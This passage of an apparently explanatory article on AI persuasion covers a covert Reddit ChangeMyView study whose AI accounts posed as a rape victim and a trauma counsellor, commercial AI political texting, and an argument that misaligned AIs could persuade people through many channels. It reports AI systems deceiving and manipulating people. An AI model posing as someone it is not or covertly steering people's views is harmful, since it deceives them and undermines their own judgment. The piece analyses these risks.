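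The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, because people who misuse AI will not follow research ethics either. Still, people who post on ChangeMyView have asked to be challenged, so they may be unusually easy to persuade. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

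The Reddit accounts were also covert, which points to a weakness in the sceptics' argument, because a successful secret campaign could look much like no campaign. Even legal campaigns can be hard to observe. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, companies that sell AI texting say their political clients don't want publicity.

Use of the technology is also still growing. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By the summer, it had reached about half that number. Campaigns began using these systems recently, which may partly explain the lack of visible effects so far. But another company reported only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million texts, so reaching more people won't help much if few of them want to talk.

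An assistant that people already use would not have to compete for attention in the same way. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a reply to the sceptics, argues that future AI systems could influence a person both directly and through her allies and social media, and that she might be unable to avoid them. Current experiments cannot test anything close to that. A more immediate concern is that someone who has relied on a chatbot for months may trust it more than she would trust a stranger who texts her before an election, and the chatbot will have many chances to renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen persuasion, because their experiments measured only the effects of short conversations with strangers.
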